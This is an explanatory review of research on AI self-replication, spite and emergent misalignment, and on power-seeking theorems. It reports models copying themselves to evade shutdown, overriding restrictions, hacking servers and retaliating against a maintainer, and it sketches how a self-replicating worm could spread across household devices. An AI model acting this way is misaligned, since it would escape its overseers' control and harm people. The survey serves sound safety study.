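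In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) at Fudan University in Shanghai told 32 AI systems to set up running copies of themselves on another device, without explaining how. Each system had ten attempts, and 11 of the 32 managed it. The success rate rose from 10% to 70% as model size increased from 14 billion to 123 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The systems already had access to the other device, so the experiment did not test whether they could break into one.

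*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a Palisade Research study, also tested hacking. The researchers told AI agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and set up a working copy of a model there.

| Model doing the copying | Model copied | Runs refused | Success in the other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen | 0 of 36 | 6% |
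| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen | 6 of 43 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen | 4 of 40 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen | 3 of 50 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen | 46 of 82 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 77 of 124 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 11 of 59 | 33% |

The rise from 6% to 81% took less than a year. Claude and GPT are closed models that can't reach their own files, so they launched copies of Qwen, an open-weight model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Only the Qwen models copied themselves, so the rise doesn't show Claude reproducing itself. In a separate run, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and spread to others in the United States, Finland and India, with each copy launching the next. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened until the researchers stopped it.

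In June 2026 a team led from the University of Toronto presented a worm directed by a language model that fits on a single graphics chip. According to the team's overview on CleverHans, the worm spreads through a network of servers, workstations and smart devices. It can use even very simple devices, because machines too weak to run the model rely on stronger ones that the worm has already taken over. But defenders could disable much of such a worm by finding the few machines that run the model.

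### Small models on household devices

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) wrote in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models might be months away from being able to replicate on internet-connected devices such as smart ovens and TV boxes. They expect such a model to be hard to stop, since disconnecting one device would leave the other copies running. Unlike ordinary malware, it could also work out how to use a device it had never encountered.

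One experiment tested whether such cheap hardware could run a capable model. The team bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each and divided Gemma 4, a Google model with 26 billion parameters, among them. No single box had enough memory for the whole model, but together they ran it at 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, or roughly 25,000 words a day. The researchers divided up the model themselves, so the experiment did not test whether the model could spread on its own.

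In another experiment, a model with 9 billion parameters had to get an AI model running on unfamiliar hardware. It succeeded on eight of the nine types the researchers tried.

The experiment closest to full self-replication used eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices and were cut off from the internet by a firewall. The researchers put a worm on one machine and told it to find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working AI model on each. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model they tested that completed every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials. In the other trial it reached seven, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report that says the copied model had 8 billion parameters.

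GLM-5.2 was too large for the imitation devices, so it directed the copying from a separate server, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). The worm copied only a much smaller model that could not organise the spread, so disconnecting GLM-5.2's server would have stopped it.

Anthropic's warning depends on small models becoming good enough to direct the copying themselves. Zhou and Freeman found that models with up to 30 billion parameters could manage many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. If small models keep improving at their historical rate, one should match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, and replicators that carry their own files might be possible soon afterwards. The researchers call the date a rough estimate, and it refers only to matching GLM-5.2 on a simplified test.

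Such a replicator would spread slowly. Stanciuc reports an expected time of a day or more for each copy, and Zhou and Freeman give a doubling time of days. At the speed of the TV boxes, an attempt that needed 30,000 tokens to plan and correct errors would take 21 hours. If the number of copies doubled every three days and each needed 15 boxes, one copy would take about seven weeks to multiply into the roughly 133,000 needed to fill a network the size of Kimwolf. The number of machines infected by the Slammer worm of 2003, which was 376 bytes long, at first doubled every 8.5 seconds.

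Defenders would therefore have weeks to respond. They could look for large files moving between devices that don't normally communicate, and internet providers could quarantine affected customers. But Kimwolf's size shows how many devices can be infected without their owners noticing. A hidden AI could plausibly survive on such devices for a long time, though their combined computing power would give it little hope of winning a conflict.

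### The critics' objections

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote that Anthropic's experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still failed to demonstrate what its headline claimed. According to Nolan, his reasons were that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, the programs were instructed to spread, and the target machines required no password. The Dispute Index lists similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and the journalist Brandon Vigliarolo. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, viewed the post more favourably, as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

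Kurtzer is right that no small model copied itself from start to finish. Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound on success in the real world, because they left the machines open to attack. Kurtzer's point about instructions shows that the experiment provides little evidence about what AIs want, but it doesn't reduce the danger from a person who gives an AI the same instructions.

In Palisade's experiment, Air and colleagues also used easy targets, giving each server a single simple weakness and no defences. The success rates would probably be much lower against a well-run company, but they may be a better guide to neglected household devices, many of which have little protection. Crawley and Tanaka also cite an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems without authorisation, so break-ins by AI agents aren't limited to easy targets that researchers set up.

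Another objection is that the most capable models are too large to copy themselves easily. Watkins, an expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, thinks it is infeasible at present for a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos to replicate itself, because it would need so many resources. Nolan notes that some leading models may have over 5 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a model that large would take 11 hours to send over a gigabit connection and more than 60 H100 chips just to hold in memory. A compressed model with 8 billion parameters could cross the same connection in about half a minute.

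This is a strong objection to the idea that a leading model could move freely across the internet. It is weaker for small models, which are becoming more capable. A large model could also hide in a few data centres, where big files and heavy computing are normal, but people could search the few sites it depended on.

Watkins thinks criminals using AI to speed up familiar attacks are a more realistic near-term concern than an AI acting alone. Changes in company policy also suggest developers gave self-replication a lower priority for a time. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic once treated self-replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards in its safety policy, but removed it from the relevant thresholds in the 2026 version. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer holds up releases. Both changes came before Anthropic's October experiments.

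### Copying that nobody asked for

The refusals in Palisade's experiment are some evidence about whether models would choose to copy themselves. GPT-5.4 refused to take part in 46 of 82 runs, and the larger Qwen model refused in 77 of 124. The percentages in the table exclude these runs. Counting them as failures would lower GPT-5.4's success rate from 33% to 15%. A refusal shows that the model wouldn't follow an instruction to break into a server and copy a model, but it doesn't show what the model would do if copying helped with some other goal.

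In two other studies, models faced situations where copying themselves might help them avoid shutdown or replacement. Pan and colleagues gave systems an unrelated task during which they could discover that people meant to shut them down, and some copied themselves elsewhere without being told to. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Meinke and others in which leading models sometimes tried to copy their files to another server after learning that a different model would replace them. These cases show that an AI can copy itself as a means to another goal, but the researchers designed the situations to bring out that behaviour.

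Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, looked for copying that arose from ordinary work. They tested 21 models and found that over half tended strongly to replicate uncontrollably under operational pressure. In one setting, each model ran an online service receiving too many requests. It had to restore the service, and the instructions didn't mention copying. The researchers counted how often it made more copies than the job required.

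Qwen-2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4 each copied themselves in all ten of their trials. Qwen made 66 copies in total, exceeding the number required every time, while Claude made 20 and never exceeded it. Qwen's extra copies may only reflect poor judgement. Running more copies is a normal way to relieve an overloaded service, and an agent that is unsure how many it needs might make extra ones to be safe.

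The researchers then told some models not to use or interfere with the shared computing resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself, but Claude Sonnet 4 continued in every trial. OpenAI's o4-mini copied itself in two trials out of ten, down from nine. When the researchers added that failure would lead to its shutdown, it copied itself in three. Zhang and colleagues treat this increase as a sign that an AI can override restrictions when its survival is threatened, but one extra trial in ten is too small a difference to support that conclusion.

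In the other setting, the model had to keep the service continuously available while an automated process kept shutting down parts of it. Claude Sonnet 4, which had never made too many copies in the first setting, did so in 90% of trials. Like Omohundro's chess robot, the model had to keep running to do its task, which gave it a good reason to make copies. This is a clear example of an instrumental goal, but weak evidence that the model valued its own survival. The model made its copies on a computer system that its operators had given it and could inspect, so the experiment didn't test whether it would try to hide.

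## The view that an AI could harm people out of spite

Spite is a wish to frustrate others for its own sake, whereas the motives described so far would lead an AI to harm people only as a means or a side effect. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, a 2023 post by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, counts an agent as spiteful even if it has this wish only under some conditions. They published it for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that tries to prevent advanced AI from causing suffering on an enormous scale. An AI that wanted to hurt people might keep them alive to do so.

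### Forms of spite and behaviour that resembles it

Macé and colleagues describe three forms of spite. An AI with generalised spite would want to frustrate anyone it dealt with. A vengeful AI would want to harm only those it thought had wronged it or broken some rule, perhaps including the engineers who tried to switch it off. An AI with group-directed spite would want to harm a particular group, such as a nation, a company's staff or all of humanity.

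An indifferent AI that needed a reservoir would flood an inhabited valley if that were the easiest way to get one, but it would choose an empty valley that was even slightly better. A spiteful AI might flood the inhabited valley even if that gave it a smaller reservoir.

Punishment can also look like spite. Suppose people cut the power to an AI's data centre, and the AI responds by blacking out a city. If it only wants to deter further attacks, it needs people to know about the blackout and connect it with what they did. A fake blackout that everyone believed in would deter them just as well. A vengeful AI would want a real blackout even if nobody found out who caused it.

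An AI might also threaten to black out a city to make people hand over computer chips. It would rather have the chips than the blackout. If people refused, it would gain nothing immediate from causing the blackout, but it might do so anyway to keep its future threats credible. The city would suffer as much as if the AI were spiteful. But people could make such threats pointless by reliably refusing to give in, whereas refusal wouldn't deter an AI that wanted the blackout for its own sake.

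These motives are hard to tell apart in practice. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the Python library Matplotlib, rejected code from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. According to The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected*, the agent then researched his background and published an article attacking his character. The article looks like revenge, but in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes it partly as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and called it a social experiment.

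### How spite makes fighting more attractive

A simple model shows how spite could lead an AI to fight when an indifferent one would settle. Let the AI's utility be its own share of some resources minus *s* times the other side's share. An indifferent AI has an *s* of zero, and a higher *s* means more spite. Suppose the AI and humanity are in dispute over 100 units. A fight would destroy 20 of them and leave the other 80 to the winner, and the AI has an 80% chance of winning. On average, then, the AI would end up with 64 units and people with 16. A settlement would give the AI 70 and people 30. The AI prefers to fight when

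64 − 16*s* > 70 − 30*s*,

or when *s* is more than 6/14, about 0.43. Fighting costs the AI 6 units but costs people 14, and a spiteful enough AI values their loss more than its own.

| Spite (*s*) | Value of the 70/30 settlement to the AI | Value of the fight to the AI | Smallest share the AI would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 64 | 64 |
| 0.25 | 62.5 | 60 | 68 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 56 | about 71 |
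| 1 | 40 | 48 | 74 |

People would do better to give up 83 units than to fight, so in this model there is always a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting, however spiteful the AI is. But people may not know how spiteful it is, and a fight could still break out if they offer 70 units to an AI that would accept no less than 74. Macé and colleagues argue that spite makes conflict more likely because a spiteful agent minds the destruction less and enjoys the victory more. They add that spite could stop well-meaning AIs from forming alliances against a misaligned one.

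A much stronger AI would need far less spite to fight. If it lost only a thousandth of a unit in the fight and people still lost 14 units, it would fight whenever *s* was above about 0.00007.

### Spite in people

Human behaviour is relevant because AI developers train their systems on what people write and do. Macé and colleagues report that few people want to do great harm to others whatever the circumstances. Hostility towards outsiders is more common and seems to have played a large part in genocides and war crimes. The wish to punish perceived wrongdoers exists in every society.

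Vengeance probably evolved because it deters attacks, but people don't seem to have deterrence in mind when they take revenge. According to a 2019 review by Jackson, Choi and Gelfand, cited by Macé and colleagues, people often say they want to prevent future harm. But when they choose a punishment, they pay more attention to whether it matches the offence than to whether it will deter anyone. In economic games, they also take revenge on partners they know they will never meet again. Evolution may therefore have turned a useful deterrent into something people want for its own sake, and training might do the same in an AI.

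### How training could produce spite

One way is through bargaining. In the table, an AI with an *s* of 1 holds out for 74 units, while an indifferent one might settle for 65. If developers rewarded agents for the size of their shares, training could favour the spiteful agent, because its opponents would know that it really would fight. Macé and colleagues call this spite as a commitment device. Spite works this way only if opponents can tell how spiteful the agent is. In mathematical models of how preferences evolve, selection doesn't favour spite or altruism when nobody can observe them.

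Ranking agents against each other could make them spiteful, even if nobody could observe their spite. Suppose an agent can either add 5 points to its own score or give up 1 point to make its only rival lose 8. Rewarding agents for their own points would favour the first action. Keeping only the higher-scoring agent would favour the second, because it puts the agent 7 points further ahead of its rival instead of 5. Over many rounds of this selection, an agent could come to value hurting its rivals. The effect would be weaker with many agents, since hurting one rival out of a thousand hardly improves an agent's rank.

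An AI that learns by copying people could also copy their habit of retaliating even when they gain nothing from it. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and four language models punish unfairness. In the game, one player divided 30 points with another while an observer watched. The observer could then spend up to nine of their own ten points to wipe out the divider's earnings. The models punished more often than people did. They punished a 16–14 split about as harshly as a 20–10 split, and having to spend more points generally deterred them less than it deterred people. The game was anonymous and each pairing lasted one round, so punishing couldn't protect the observer later.

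This shows that models will pay to harm someone who has broken a norm, but not that they will take revenge, because the observer had not been wronged. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found little sign of grudges in a game where players contribute to a common pot and can pay to punish one another. How much a model punished others was almost unrelated to how much it had been punished in the previous round, with correlations between −0.13 and 0.12. Some models punished generous contributors more than stingy ones, but this pattern changed with the model's size and the word used for the punishment, whereas a settled preference would probably be more stable.

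Spite could also result from a useful habit that generalises badly. Suppose two agents learn to cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal for ever. Since both cooperate, neither carries out the punishment during training, so they never learn that it is too harsh. If one then betrays the other after training, the punishment could be far out of proportion to the offence. Macé and colleagues suggest that a desire to punish might also be simpler for a model to learn than how to work out what each punishment would achieve.

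### Hostility after narrow training

Some experiments have made current models openly hostile to people. Training a model to behave badly at one narrow task makes it behave badly in many other situations, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming and advocated enslaving humans.

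Wang and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on good advice had no such effect. The team also produced misalignment by rewarding a model for wrong answers, without showing it any examples to copy.

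Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the experiment by training four open-weight models on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law and security. They asked each model eight open-ended questions 30 times. Between 17% and 35% of the answers were misaligned, compared with less than 0.5% after training on good advice. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%.

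A model can become misaligned even when its training material is harmless. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists an experiment in which GPT-4.1 was trained only to express unpopular tastes in areas such as music and architecture, and then gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time. In another experiment, models learned to cheat on harmless tasks such as writing poems. After this training, GPT-4.1 wrote fantasies about setting up a dictatorship and encouraged users to poison their husbands.

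In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) used another model to score answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better-aligned answers.

| Model | Before training | After training on secure code | After training on insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

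Training on insecure code lowered every score, but training on secure code also lowered the two Qwen scores, so part of the Qwen drop probably came from retraining itself.

All of these figures include more than hostility. Wang and colleagues count any answer that promotes illegal or unethical acts as misaligned, and many of the bad answers were reckless or sarcastic advice. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect varies between questions, and that a model's internal activity before the narrow training helps predict which answers will go wrong afterwards.

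### A preference or an imitated character

The leading explanation is that the model is playing a malicious character. *The Persona Selection Model*, by the Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), argues that language models learn to imitate many real and fictional characters from their training text. Later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. Someone who slips security flaws into code without warning is probably not helpful, so training on such code leads the model to portray its assistant as malicious. A malicious character is also likely to say hostile things about humanity.

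Studies of the models' internal activity support this. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks that activity into separate features. The feature with the most influence on misalignment was most active on speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it improved the behaviour of the retrained models. Some reasoning models that had learned to give wrong answers mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their reasoning.

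Vetter and colleagues got one of their models to give misaligned answers 62% of the time by strengthening a single feature. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated features of this kind, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Retraining the models on those documents didn't reliably make them misaligned, but retraining them on questions and answers that an AI had written from the same material did. Training on stories about villains may therefore have less effect than training on answers written in a villain's voice.

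The character isn't always consistent. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained copies of one model on six kinds of bad material and asked each copy whether it was more like an aligned AI or a misaligned one. The copies trained on risky finance, extreme sports and bad medical advice chose the misaligned AI in 96–100% of trials. Those trained on insecure code, security and legal advice chose the aligned AI every time, although they also gave many harmful answers. Costa and Vicente found that harmful training also makes the other characters a model plays give more extreme answers. When GPT-4o played 100 different people answering a questionnaire about morality, the share of answers at the extreme ends of the scale rose from 19% to 73% after harmful training and to 48% after harmless training.

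This evidence fits a model imitating a character better than one that wants to hurt people for its own sake. An agent with that desire would have a reason to protect it and would sometimes give up other things to satisfy it. The hostile models gave up nothing by answering maliciously, and Wang and colleagues removed almost all of the misalignment in GPT-4o with a few hundred harmless examples. To test for spite, researchers would have to check whether a model would hurt someone even when doing so meant giving up something it was trying to get.

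A model playing a vengeful villain could black out a city if it controlled the power grid, whether or not the model itself wanted anything. Marks and colleagues warn that if the assistant character believes people have mistreated it, the model may portray the character as resentful and might then sabotage its developer. They leave open whether a model could also have goals of its own, separate from the character's.

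### The wish to remake people

An AI could care a great deal about people, bear them no ill will, and still destroy them if it wanted them to be different. The improved copy of humanity that Soares expects is one example. Another AI might want people to be as happy as possible and keep them permanently drugged. One that wanted everyone to agree might rewrite their brains, and one that wanted to end suffering might kill everyone painlessly.

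Such an AI would gain nothing from people's frustration. It would be just as satisfied if it persuaded everyone to want the change, and it would meet less resistance. A spiteful AI, by contrast, would lose interest in a change that people had come to want.

Staying out of the way would do little to protect people from an AI that wanted to remake humanity. An indifferent AI might ignore a remote island until it had a use for it, but this AI would want to change the islanders too. It would at least have a reason to protect people from famine and war until it had carried out its plan, unless that plan was to kill them.

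Training might produce a wish of this kind more easily than spite, because developers already reward AIs for having particular effects on people. An AI rewarded for pleasing users might come to value approval for its own sake, and it could get the most approval from people it had altered to approve of everything. The emergent misalignment experiments also contain hints of such wishes. When Vetter and colleagues strengthened one feature in Google's Gemma 2, the model wrote about being worshipped by the whole world. Strengthening another feature made it write moral rules for men and women.

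### Why spite may be unlikely and why researchers study it

Spite would rarely help an AI achieve some other goal. Hurting people uses up resources and makes enemies, so an AI whose goal is to calculate digits of pi would usually calculate more of them if it were not spiteful. Companies also train their models to be helpful, and few customers would pay for a hostile one. Generalised spite is rare even among people, whose ancestors competed with one another for food and mates.

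Most conceivable goals have nothing to do with frustrating people, but this is weak evidence against spite because training doesn't choose goals at random. Developers start with human writing, which is full of revenge, and in the experiments a little extra training was enough to bring out a malicious character. A better reason to think spite unlikely is that hurting people would set back the AI's other goals, though this matters less if the AI is so powerful that the setback would be almost nothing.

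Researchers study spite because its consequences could be worse than extinction. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* lists sadism and spitefulness among the traits to prevent, and argues that powerful AIs with these traits could bring about outcomes "significantly worse than destruction of all value". If an AI is going to be misaligned, the group would rather it be indifferent to people than malicious.

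A powerful AI could keep people alive and suffering with very little energy, since all human bodies together use about one part in 500 trillion of the Sun's output. The weight this possibility deserves depends partly on a moral judgement. Someone who thinks such a future would be ten times as bad as extinction should worry as much about a 1% chance of it as about a 10% chance of extinction.

Macé and colleagues also focus on spite because agents tend to protect their preferences. A change that made an AI's preferences less spiteful might therefore last, even if its developers failed to give it the other goals they intended.

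### Changing training to reduce spite

Macé and colleagues propose changes to training. Developers could reward agents for benefiting others and judge them on their own scores instead of their rank. They could replace games in which one side's gain is the other's loss with tasks that teach the same skills. They could tell the people whose behaviour an AI copies not to retaliate pointlessly, and remove spiteful examples from the data. They could also search for situations that provoke spite and penalise it there.

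Developers could keep some bad behaviour from spreading by changing the instructions that accompany it in the training data, a method known as inoculation prompting. If the user's request openly asks for insecure code, the model can learn to write it without becoming broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which doesn't teach the child to bully. However, the Center on Long-Term Risk notes that instructions similar to those used in training can still bring out the unwanted behaviour later. Marks and colleagues also suggest giving models more stories about admirable AIs to imitate.

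All of these methods require a way to recognise spite. People may want an AI to punish cheating or resist an attack, but an AI could do either to deter others or to hurt them. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* proposes identifying the traits that make catastrophic conflict more likely, designing tests for them and running those tests on current systems.

It is also unclear whether changes to early training would affect the goals of a much more capable AI. If an AI's early tendencies become its final goals, removing spite early could have a lasting benefit. If its goals instead depend on what training rewards overall, regardless of order, developers would have to stop rewarding spite altogether. In *A case for model persona research*, Warncke, Riché and Tan acknowledge that shaping an AI's traits may be misguided if the AI turns out to be a perfectly rational maximiser. This is a serious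 problem for work on habits and characters, but less so for work on spite, because even a perfect maximiser would act differently if hurting people were part of what it maximised.

Another objection is that a less spiteful AI would be easier to exploit. In the earlier example, a rival that knew an AI had no spite could offer it 65 units instead of 74. If the AI was acting on people's behalf, those people would lose the difference. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small because the rival may not know how spiteful the AI is, or may already have committed to a demand. If the AI is misaligned, a worse deal for it is not necessarily a loss for people.

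The objection is strongest where AIs can inspect one another's preferences, which is also where bargaining would most favour spite. But an AI wouldn't need to enjoy revenge to get the better deal. If it could bind itself to reject unfair offers, and its rivals could verify this, it would be as hard to exploit as a spiteful AI and would have no wish to hurt anyone who treated it fairly.

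## Whether almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek power over people

The six views first disagree about how much follows from the thesis of instrumental convergence. Writers now often discuss the thesis in terms of power, since survival, money, computers and knowledge all help an agent get what it wants. An AI whose goal is to calculate pi could calculate more digits if it controlled every power station. This does not show that it would try to seize them, or that it would go ahead if people lost control of their future as a result.

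### Three claims about power

The philosopher Thorstad separates three claims that are easy to confuse. The weakest is that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of agents would probably pursue power. The strongest is that they would pursue so much power that humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose control if they succeeded. Thorstad accepts that money would help with many personal goals, but wouldn't rob a bank even if escape were certain, because other people's welfare, fairness and the law matter too. Most people want some money, far fewer would badly hurt others to get it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world.

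The six views need different claims.

| View | What it needs |
|---|---|
| An indifferent AI destroys humanity | Catastrophic pursuit of power, by at least one AI strong enough to succeed |
| An AI keeps people for their use | Pursuit of survival and resources; catastrophic pursuit only if it rules people by force |
| An AI leaves Earth | Pursuit of resources, but not to the point of ruining Earth first |
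| Slight concern spares people | None of the three, and it is compatible with all of them, since people could lose all power and live |
| An AI hides in networks | Pursuit of survival; nothing at all if copies spread without a motive |
| An AI harms people out of spite | None, though power would help it do more harm |

The bank example shows that an agent with several values may leave something useful alone. It is less reassuring about an AI that is indifferent to people, which might avoid a robbery because it is risky or wastes time, but not for the victims' sake. Defenders of the catastrophic claim therefore have to show either that AIs will lack such restraining values or that almost any set of values would be too weak to restrain them.

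### Why most reward functions favour staying on

The best-known attempt at a proof is *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). It considers agents that follow a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each state of the world, and examines what the best course of action looks like across all the reward functions an agent might have.

A small example shows how the argument works. An AI can let its operators switch it off permanently, or it can stay on and then settle permanently in state A or state B. At every step it receives the reward for its current state, and it tries to maximize its long-run average reward. Suppose the three final states (off, A and B) have rewards of 3, 2 and 1, in any of the six possible orders.

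| Reward for being off | Reward for A | Reward for B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Switch off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Switch off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |

Staying on is best in four cases out of six. Whenever being off is worth more than A, swapping those two rewards produces a reward function for which A is worth more than being off. A is therefore better than shutdown under at least as many reward functions as it is worse, and B gives the AI a further reason to stay on. If there were 999 lasting states besides shutdown, shutdown would be best in only one case in a thousand. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that when one branch contains a copy of everything another branch offers, the larger branch is better under at least as many reward functions as the smaller one. If the larger branch also offers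 something more that could be worth choosing, it is better under more reward functions than the smaller one.

They measure power as an agent's average ability to achieve its goals from a given state:

Power(*s*) = (1 − *γ*)/*γ* × the average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for the present state, *V*(*s*) is the largest total reward the agent could collect starting from that state, and *γ*, between 0 and 1, is how much the agent values reward one step later compared with reward now. The average runs over possible reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in the off state has a power of 1/2. An agent that can settle in the better of two states has a power of 2/3, and one that can choose among nine has a power of 9/10.

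The video game Pac-Man is a more realistic example. If a ghost is about to catch the player from the left, going left leads to a single "game over" state, while going in other directions leaves thousands of lasting possibilities open. Avoiding the ghost is best under most reward functions, even though most of them don't resemble the game's own score.

The theorem assumes a finite number of states and an agent that sees everything relevant about its situation and chooses perfectly. The result about shutdown also assumes that the agent cares about the distant future, because an agent that cared only about the next step would gain nothing from keeping its options open. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* extends the argument to agents that choose imperfectly or learn as they go. Neither result carries over directly to a trained AI, because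 it may end up wanting something other than the reward its developers used in training. Turner has since argued that trained systems do not optimise reward.

### From staying on to taking over

Avoiding shutdown is very different from ruling the world. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they acknowledge not yet understanding when seeking power in their sense takes power away from anyone else. Thorstad objects that this step confuses two questions. An AI bent on disempowering humanity would resist shutdown, which is a reason to think people couldn't easily stop it, but not that an AI would want to disempower them in the first place. Even an AI that wanted to save the whales would have more power, in the theorem's sense, if it stayed on.

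The objection is correct about the theorem. The argument also needs a reason to think that people limit the AI's options, and the theorem doesn't give one. Soares tries to give one with his arguments about land, sunlight and rival AIs, so the case for catastrophe depends much more on those arguments than on the mathematics.

Thorstad next objects to predicting an AI's choice by counting states. Suppose the operators replace the off state with a network of a thousand connected states, which Thorstad calls Dreamland, where the AI only counts sheep and can never leave. In the small example, Dreamland would contain the best state for 1,000 of every 1,002 orderings of the rewards. If the count predicts behaviour, developers can make an AI harmless by offering it Dreamland. If a clever AI would instead see that the sheep-counting states are all much the same, the number of states on a branch is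 a poor guide to its choice, and the argument about shutdown loses its support too.

A defender of the theorem could reply that the goals people give AIs mostly concern the outside world. An AI calculating pi would get no digits in Dreamland, however many options it had there. This is a good reply, but it relies on information about the AI's goal, and the theorem was attractive because it seemed to need none.

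The last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on the values it would have if someone shuffled them. In Thorstad's example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a mugger, but that doesn't mean he avoids being one by luck. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more orderings that favor crime, without making any of them more likely. Counting reward functions helps us estimate risk only if training could easily have produced the shuffled values.

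Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They acknowledge that designers try to choose good reward functions, but say it may still be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. The experiments on emergent misalignment also suggest that an AI's values are less secure than a well-brought-up person's, since a little retraining could turn a model hostile. But the retrained models took on a recognisable character rather than a random mix of values. Predicting such changes requires knowing about the training data, which a count of possible reward functions leaves out.

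### What follows from random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are random. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and randomly assigns a number to how much she wants each way the world might turn out. In a single choice between two actions, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either one. This holds even if one of them would bring her money, technology or a longer life, because she might dislike the world in which she has them.

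Some biases do appear in more complicated choices. Sia leans towards actions that have more certain results, keep her present desires, or leave her more choices later. The last bias arises, for example, if someone offers Sia a different prize on each of ten days and the game ends when she takes one. She takes the first prize only if she likes it more than all nine others. If she is equally likely to prefer any of the ten, she waits nine times out of ten.

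The bias towards keeping her desires has a similar source. Suppose Sia can keep them and then choose freely between tea and coffee, or change them in a way that guarantees she will choose tea. Changing them is better only if she prefers tea with changed desires to either drink with unchanged desires. If the values of these three outcomes come from the same random process, that happens one time in three. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute even this item on Bostrom's list, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow's calculation doesn't depend on such a requirement, because the agent only has to compare the outcomes by its present desires.

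Having more choices later is different from staying alive. Gallow imagines that Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of death and the same choice again if she survives. Roulette opens up more possible plans, so if Sia picks a whole plan in advance and sticks to it, she will usually play. Killing people might reduce her later choices, since other agents create many of the decisions she would face.

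Gallow also warns that one outcome can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. Someone asked to name a number up to a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't pick either. He concludes that the biases at best weakly support the idea that catastrophe is the default outcome.

Gallow proves that if Sia has *n* actions to choose from, and her desires can depend on which one she takes, she has at least a 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of choosing any given action. With three actions, the minimum is 25%, which would be an unacceptable risk if one of them were to disempower humanity. With twenty, the minimum falls below one in 500,000, so the figure depends heavily on how finely one divides Sia's options.

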